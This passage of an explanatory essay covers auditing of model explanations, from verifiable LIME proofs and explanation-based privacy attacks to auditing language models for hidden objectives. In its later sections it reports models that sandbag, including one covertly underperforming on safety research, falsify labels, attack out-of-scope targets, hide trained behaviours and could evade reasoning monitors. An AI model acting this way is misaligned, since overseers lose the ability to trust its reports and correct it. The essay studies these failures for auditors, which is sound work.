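Such proofs are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating LIME's calculation inside them. For example, the proof doesn't search for the best weighted sum again. It shows only that the bank's answer is close to the best possible one, which takes less work. They tested the system on three sets of financial and census records, with small neural networks and with forests of five or six decision trees. These are the average costs for the networks, using 300 altered copies per explanation on a server with 64 processors:

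| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

BorderLIME looks for a nearby input that gets the opposite decision, then explains the model there. This helps applicants far from the borderline, because the model may give the same answer to every altered copy of their application, leaving LIME with nothing to explain.

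The burden on the applicant is negligible. Each explanation takes 1.17 minutes, so a bank would need about 20 hours of one server's time for 1,000 of them, which is practical for loans. But the networks tested had only two layers of 16 units, and many commercial models are far larger. Converting the test networks to the whole-number arithmetic that the proofs require also reduced accuracy by about 1%.

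A valid proof shows that the committed model made this decision, and that the agreed version of LIME, run with the agreed settings and the joint seed, produced this explanation from the same model. It doesn't show that the explanation is faithful or that the model is fair. If the bank has trained its network to behave harmlessly on LIME's altered copies, a misleading explanation will still come with a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a bank from training a model this way, and suggest a further proof covering the training itself.

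The commitment also has to be the same for everyone. A bank that sent each applicant a different string could still prepare a different model for each of them. The bank therefore needs to publish one string where all applicants can see it. Applicants can then compare decisions made months apart, because the same model must have produced them all.

An examiner can use commitments too. She could publish one for her random draw and her private answers before the audit and open it afterwards, which would show that she hadn't picked the test after seeing the results. A sensible arrangement might look like this:

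| Item | Before the audit | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner's methods and settings | She publishes them | Anyone can repeat the analysis |
| Her draw of a method and seed | She commits to it | She reveals it and makes a new draw next time |
| Her private answers | She commits to them | She shows them to a court if the bank disputes the result, then replaces them |
| The bank's model | The bank commits to it | The bank proves how it produced each explanation |

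The order matters, because the bank has to commit to its model before the examiner reveals or uses her draw.

### What an explanation gives away

An explainer who supports a conclusion with evidence also shows the adversary what she can detect. The United States faced this problem in late 1995, when its satellites photographed what looked like preparations for an Indian nuclear test at Pokhran. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Ambassador Frank Wisner showed one of the photographs to the prime minister's principal secretary that December and warned him that a test would backfire. *The New York Times* published the story on 15 December.

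India didn't carry out a nuclear test in 1995. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) credits American pressure, though prime minister Narasimha Rao may never have intended to go beyond preparations. On 11 and 13 May 1998, under a new government, India carried out several tests that surprised American intelligence. The Archive writes that the Indians had learned from 1995 and earlier episodes, and had hidden the work at Pokhran far better.

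Concealment wasn't the only reason for the surprise. Satellite images could have given a warning, but analysts didn't examine them in time. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, argues that analysts should have paid much more attention to signs of a test because the new governing party had promised to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. The Archive also doesn't say how much India learned from the photograph itself, rather than from the newspaper story or the fact that the Americans had noticed.

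Showing the photograph may still have been the right decision. A warning without evidence would have been easier to dismiss, and the next test came more than two years later. But the disclosure probably made the next preparations harder to detect, so the Americans needed a new way to watch the site before relying on the old one again.

Model explanations leak information in a similar way. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, find out whether somebody's record was in its training data, or reconstruct private information about a person.

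Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. In one of these studies, an attacker trained a copy of a small digit-recognition network to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient maps, but needed 1,000 queries when the network returned only labels. For a linear model, one gradient reveals all the weights. Counterfactual explanations also help an attacker because they show where the model's decision boundary lies. In a study on census data, a copy trained on 1,000 of them agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

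Explanations can also reveal private information about the person they concern. Suppose a linear lending model adds 0.5 points for every thousand of income, and the average income is 40,000. An exact SHAP score of −5 for income then means that the applicant earns 10,000 less than average, or 30,000. Anyone who knows the model and sees her explanation can work out her income, even if she removed it from the letter.

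Attack results vary widely between settings. In one study of counterfactuals, an attacker who accepted a 1% false alarm rate identified about 5% of the training records in one dataset, while several attacks on other datasets did little better than guessing. Many studies also improved the attack while adding explanations, so the explanations don't account for all of the improvement. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday recommend comparing each attack with the same attack without explanations.

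None of the defences examined covers every route of attack. Training a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result, protects the people in the training data but not a new applicant whose explanation somebody intercepts. It also doesn't stop a competitor from copying the model. Limiting queries does little when each answer reveals a lot or an attacker spreads requests over many accounts. Turning explanations off doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an attacker can sometimes compute similar ones from the predictions.

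Some of this leakage could help an auditor. If applicants pooled their explanations to build a copy of the bank's model, they could search the copy for incoherent pairs without the bank noticing or limiting their queries. But Le Merrer and Trédan found such pairs in at most 4.25% of their comparisons between real profiles, so a copy that is wrong 7% of the time would produce many false ones. The applicants would have to confirm each pair on the bank's model.

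### Reasons that the recipient can contest

The bank can cite these risks as a reason to tell applicants less. The risks are real, but a bank that wants its refusals to be hard to contest can also use them as an excuse. Yadav and colleagues point out that a revealing explanation could help an applicant prove discrimination in court.

An applicant can contest a reason for denial if the bank tells her which facts about her it used and what different facts would have led to approval. She can then correct a wrong record, compare her case with other people's, or hold the bank to its promise when her circumstances change. The bank can tell her this without revealing the model's weights, a gradient map or the examiner's next random draw, but it must reveal some detail about the decision boundary, which also helps people copy the model.

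The bank could limit the leak by giving each applicant one or two such changes instead of dozens, since having more counterfactuals, and more varied ones, makes copying easier. To stop the bank from picking only harmless ones, a regulator could fix the rule for choosing, such as the smallest change the applicant could realistically make, and require the bank to prove that it followed the rule. An examiner bound to confidentiality could see the rest.

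Banks also worry that applicants will use explanations to game the model. How much this matters depends on what the explanation leads applicants to change. If a letter tells an applicant to pay off a debt and she does, she becomes a better risk, which is what the bank should want. If she can get approval by rewording her job title, the explanation has exposed a weakness in the model that the bank should fix.

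The argument for withholding details is strongest when the recipient may be the adversary. A stranger who uploads a doctored photograph can use a heat map to improve his next attempt, as the AttaXAI attack does. The operator can keep the map for her own analysts and still let him contest the decision by telling him the label, the rule it triggered and how to request a human review. An honest user whose photograph was mislabelled loses little this way, as long as the reviewer judges the photograph itself and doesn't just check that the map looks plausible.

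## Auditing a language model that may know how it is examined

A lending model can recognise an examiner's queries only if its owner adds a detector. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, may not need one. Its answers can depend on what it learned about auditing in training and on signs that the current conversation is a test. An auditor can ask it to explain itself, but the explanation is just another output from the same model.

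Research on auditing is public, so it can end up in training data. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, also released the models they had used to test auditors. A model that has learned about a method can't necessarily defeat it, but text alone can shape a model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave models new habits by training them on 40,000 invented documents describing those habits. These documents were about the fictional assistant that the models were playing, so a general paper about auditing probably has a weaker effect. An auditor following Kerckhoffs's principle would assume that the model has learned her published methods, and would keep her test prompts private.

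### How a model comes to mislead

A developer may hide something in a model. The evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers do it themselves, so it shows that hiding is possible but not how often companies do it.

Training can also unintentionally reward misleading explanations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to secretly break rules or deliberately underperform. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, this greatly reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. OpenAI warned that such training can teach a model to scheme "more carefully and covertly". Futurism presents this as a finding, but in the quoted sentence OpenAI only calls it a major way such training can fail.

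Finally, a model might mislead even if no developer planted the behaviour and training did not directly reward it. The most relevant evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI report that compared matched coding tasks, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. Most of Astra's gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where the model wrote in its reasoning that it had decided to withhold help.

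The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI also removed every case in which the reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model treats these tasks as questionable but avoids refusing openly. If earlier safety training caused this behaviour, it did so by accident. Either way, a user who trusted Astra's account of its work would have been misled.

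Whether the auditor can trust the developer depends on where the behaviour she is looking for came from. A developer who has hidden it may also falsify the training records. If the behaviour is accidental or comes from the model, the developer usually wants the auditor to succeed and can give her the real records.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden property and other teams try to find it. The first team knows the right answer, so the auditors can be scored, as on *Fool Us*.

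Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They had trained their model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

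AuditBench therefore uses a software investigator, which can start fresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They taught models each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it.

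At first, the models often confessed to their trained behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used conversations from which a language model had removed the confessions. The other, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The researchers combined fourteen behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of training against confession, producing 56 models.

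The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one was correct.

Auditing through ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, like chat, used only the model's text. One had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0% success), another had it write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), and a third chose the opening words of its reply (51.6%). The tools reached these rates when a second language model supplied varied prompts. Without that help, none of the three did better than chat.

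White-box tools, which here means tools that read or change the model's internal activity, helped only with some models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training to resist | Effect of white-box tools, on average | Text-only tools with varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Confessions removed | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Up to 86.6% |
| Demonstrations | Confessions removed | Almost none, at about 34% | Modest gains |
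| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse than chat | Up to 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points worse than chat | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% for the models in the first row to 22.2% for those in the last. Someone who tested an auditing tool only on the easiest models would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

Extra access can make an auditor worse because she may misread the evidence it produces. One tool altered the models' internal activity to make their answers more honest. The altered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these false leads, so its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the investigator drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. For example, summaries of one model's conversations directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the investigator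 mistook this for sycophancy.

Some tools did help the investigator decide what to ask about. Models that were sceptical of AI regulation showed this only when discussing specific legislation. Using chat alone, the investigator uncovered the behaviour in one such model in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can interpret, it succeeded in 8. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy.

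These percentages don't translate directly to a real audit. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. The behaviours also came from narrow retraining, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops over a model's whole training. A more capable investigator, though, might use the same tools better.

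The planted behaviour can also be too weak to test an auditor fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, and the paper's detection method worked on all of them, but this doesn't show whether it would work on subtler behaviours.

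### Models that underperform on purpose

Taylor and colleagues included clean models in their game, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with the research group FAR.AI. The hidden property was sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless the input contained a password, which let the team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the team gave two of them harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had 80 more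 hours, when they could also retrain the models on up to 16 correct examples per test.

The auditors gave these overall probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one cybersecurity test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
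| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly without retraining and two with it. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. Before retraining, the auditors also wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

The final score understates the value of retraining. Retraining on a single correct example of a test restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test. But the auditors ran out of time to try this on Yew or on the cybersecurity test. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak. Some mistakes would have remained, because retraining sometimes improved benign models too.

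Retraining is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because a model's improvement could come from undoing sandbagging or from ordinary learning. An auditor who wants to accuse someone of hiding an ability has to tell which it was, though a developer who only needs to know what the model can do may not care.

The probes did better than reading transcripts, but the harmless oddities triggered them too, and the auditors didn't trust the results enough to use them. The rules also favoured the probes, because the opposing team could not train its models against white-box detectors, which a dishonest developer could do. A password is an artificial reason to underperform, and this kind of sandbagging may be unusually easy to undo. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one team of auditors and ten models, five of which came from a simpler trial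 game.

### When the model notices the test

None of these games shows how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being evaluated. Researchers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by searching the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo reports that 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting contained remarks showing awareness of being tested, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concludes that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence that Astra is aligned, or that it is misaligned. The awareness rates count only what the model writes down, so the true rates could be higher.

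More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra producing the final turn. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When a language model had to choose which of two runs was the original, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

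A remark about being tested doesn't show that the model acted on it. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade it more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, which it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence about real use. But AISI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before taking forbidden actions.

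An auditor should report results separately for runs with and without signs of awareness. OpenAI did this for the replayed tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness. The improvement doesn't seem to depend on awareness that Astra stated, but unstated awareness could still have contributed.

The trend is unfavourable for auditors. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the previous version, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

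### Training against an explainer

A developer who finds bad behaviour through a model's explanations may want to train it away. This can make the explanations useless as evidence, because the model can score better either by behaving better or by describing its behaviour differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor that reads its explanations catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for each flag, and flags fall to 9. The model may now misbehave in only 10 runs, with the monitor still catching 90% of them, or it may still misbehave in 100, with the monitor catching only 9%. The number of flags is the same in both cases, so the developer needs another check, not used in training, to distinguish them.

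AuditBench deliberately demonstrates the second outcome. Training against confessions greatly reduced how often the models confessed, even on prompts not used in training. But all 56 models still showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the original model did, so the drop in confessions was not a sign of improvement.

Heo and colleagues similarly retrained image classifiers to produce false heat maps, but the classifier's owner had to choose the false map. A developer who penalises incriminating explanations may create the same problem while trying to make the model safer.

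Choosing between models can also have this effect, though more weakly, as with the bank that keeps the model whose explanations look most harmless. The model with the fewest flags may only be the one on which the monitor works least well. An auditor should ask which checks influenced training or selection, and give most weight to those that influenced neither.

### The chain of thought as evidence

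A chain of thought can reveal how a model reached an answer, but it may leave out things that influenced the answer. OpenAI measures how useful a chain of thought is by asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first model did. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, they ask which steps the first model took, or whether its work has some property that they can measure independently.

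The score multiplies the rate at which the monitor recognises misbehaviour by the rate at which it clears good behaviour. If it catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears no good runs.

On this measure, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that often omitted evidence the monitor needed, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. But in a test about patients' opinions in health queries, the gap remained even in longer reasoning. The patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of that opinion. These explanations were unfaithful even though nobody in this test had tried to make the model hide anything.

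A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but one that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse. An auditor with access to everything still has more evidence than one who reads only the reasoning. In OpenAI's tests of prompted sabotage, one sensitive monitor that saw the full record caught almost every case. OpenAI's production system, which must limit false alarms, sometimes failed to give such cases its highest priority.

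Astra is also far better than earlier models at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing it in lowercase. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and wants it to be low, because a model that can shape its reasoning may be able to disguise it. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

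Six months earlier, this measure had looked reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on reasoning chains of 10,000 characters. Longer chains are harder to control, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's. The study behind the article also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, made reasoning less controllable, but Astra's reasoning became more controllable during this kind of training.

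OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning. If so, avoiding training against the chain of thought is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought stays informative. A later OpenAI study, described by Inc. Russia, links the general decline in transparency to growing capabilities, design choices, training methods and the cost of long reasoning. It also cautions that a model's control over its reasoning doesn't prove deception, since models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some of its tests.

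OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability has decreased and that the model could evade monitors of its reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that requires a lot of written reasoning should still leave traces. But Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning. The publication Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

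OpenAI released Astra partly because its alignment tests showed better behaviour than Sol's. Some of those tests depend on the same weakened evidence. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought and found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. A drop that large isn't established, and Astra's better results on tests scored by actions alone, which are stronger evidence, count against it. But some of the apparent improvement could come from less revealing reasoning.

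### What an auditor can conclude from finding nothing

Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model hides something. Let *d* be the chance that the audit would catch it, and *f* the chance that the audit would wrongly accuse a clean model. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the probability *p* that a model has a hidden behaviour is 10% before the audit, and the audit never flags a clean model. If the audit catches 87% of hidden behaviours, roughly the best result on AuditBench's easiest models, finding nothing lowers the probability to 1.4%. If it catches 22%, the average for the hardest models, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 8%. If that weaker audit also flags 30% of clean models, finding nothing raises the probability to 11%, because the audit clears clean models less often than models with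 hidden behaviours. Something similar happened in the sandbagging game before retraining, when the only model the auditors cleared was a sandbagger.

Many test runs without a failure don't solve this problem. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It found none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. When *n* independent runs show no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 0.015% here. That limit applies only to uses that resemble the test. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the runs as tests, only 10,000 runs count and the limit doubles. If it recognises all of them, the runs put no limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

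An auditor can estimate *d* and *f* by running her own auditing game. A colleague plants behaviours in some copies of the model, confirms that the behaviours work, and mixes those copies with clean ones. The auditor then examines all the copies without knowing which are clean. The detection rate applies to the kinds of behaviour the colleague planted, and may overstate how often she would detect behaviours that developed on their own.

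With those figures, she can say that her methods didn't find certain behaviours they would probably have found if they were present, but she can't say that the model hides nothing. She should also state what access she had, how long she spent, and which of her checks the developer had already used in training. If she had only the chain of thought, finding nothing in Astra is weaker evidence than finding nothing in Sol.

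An auditor's conclusion can become outdated when people use the model in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access. An auditor who had found nothing with the earlier tests would have needed to repeat the audit with the new ones.
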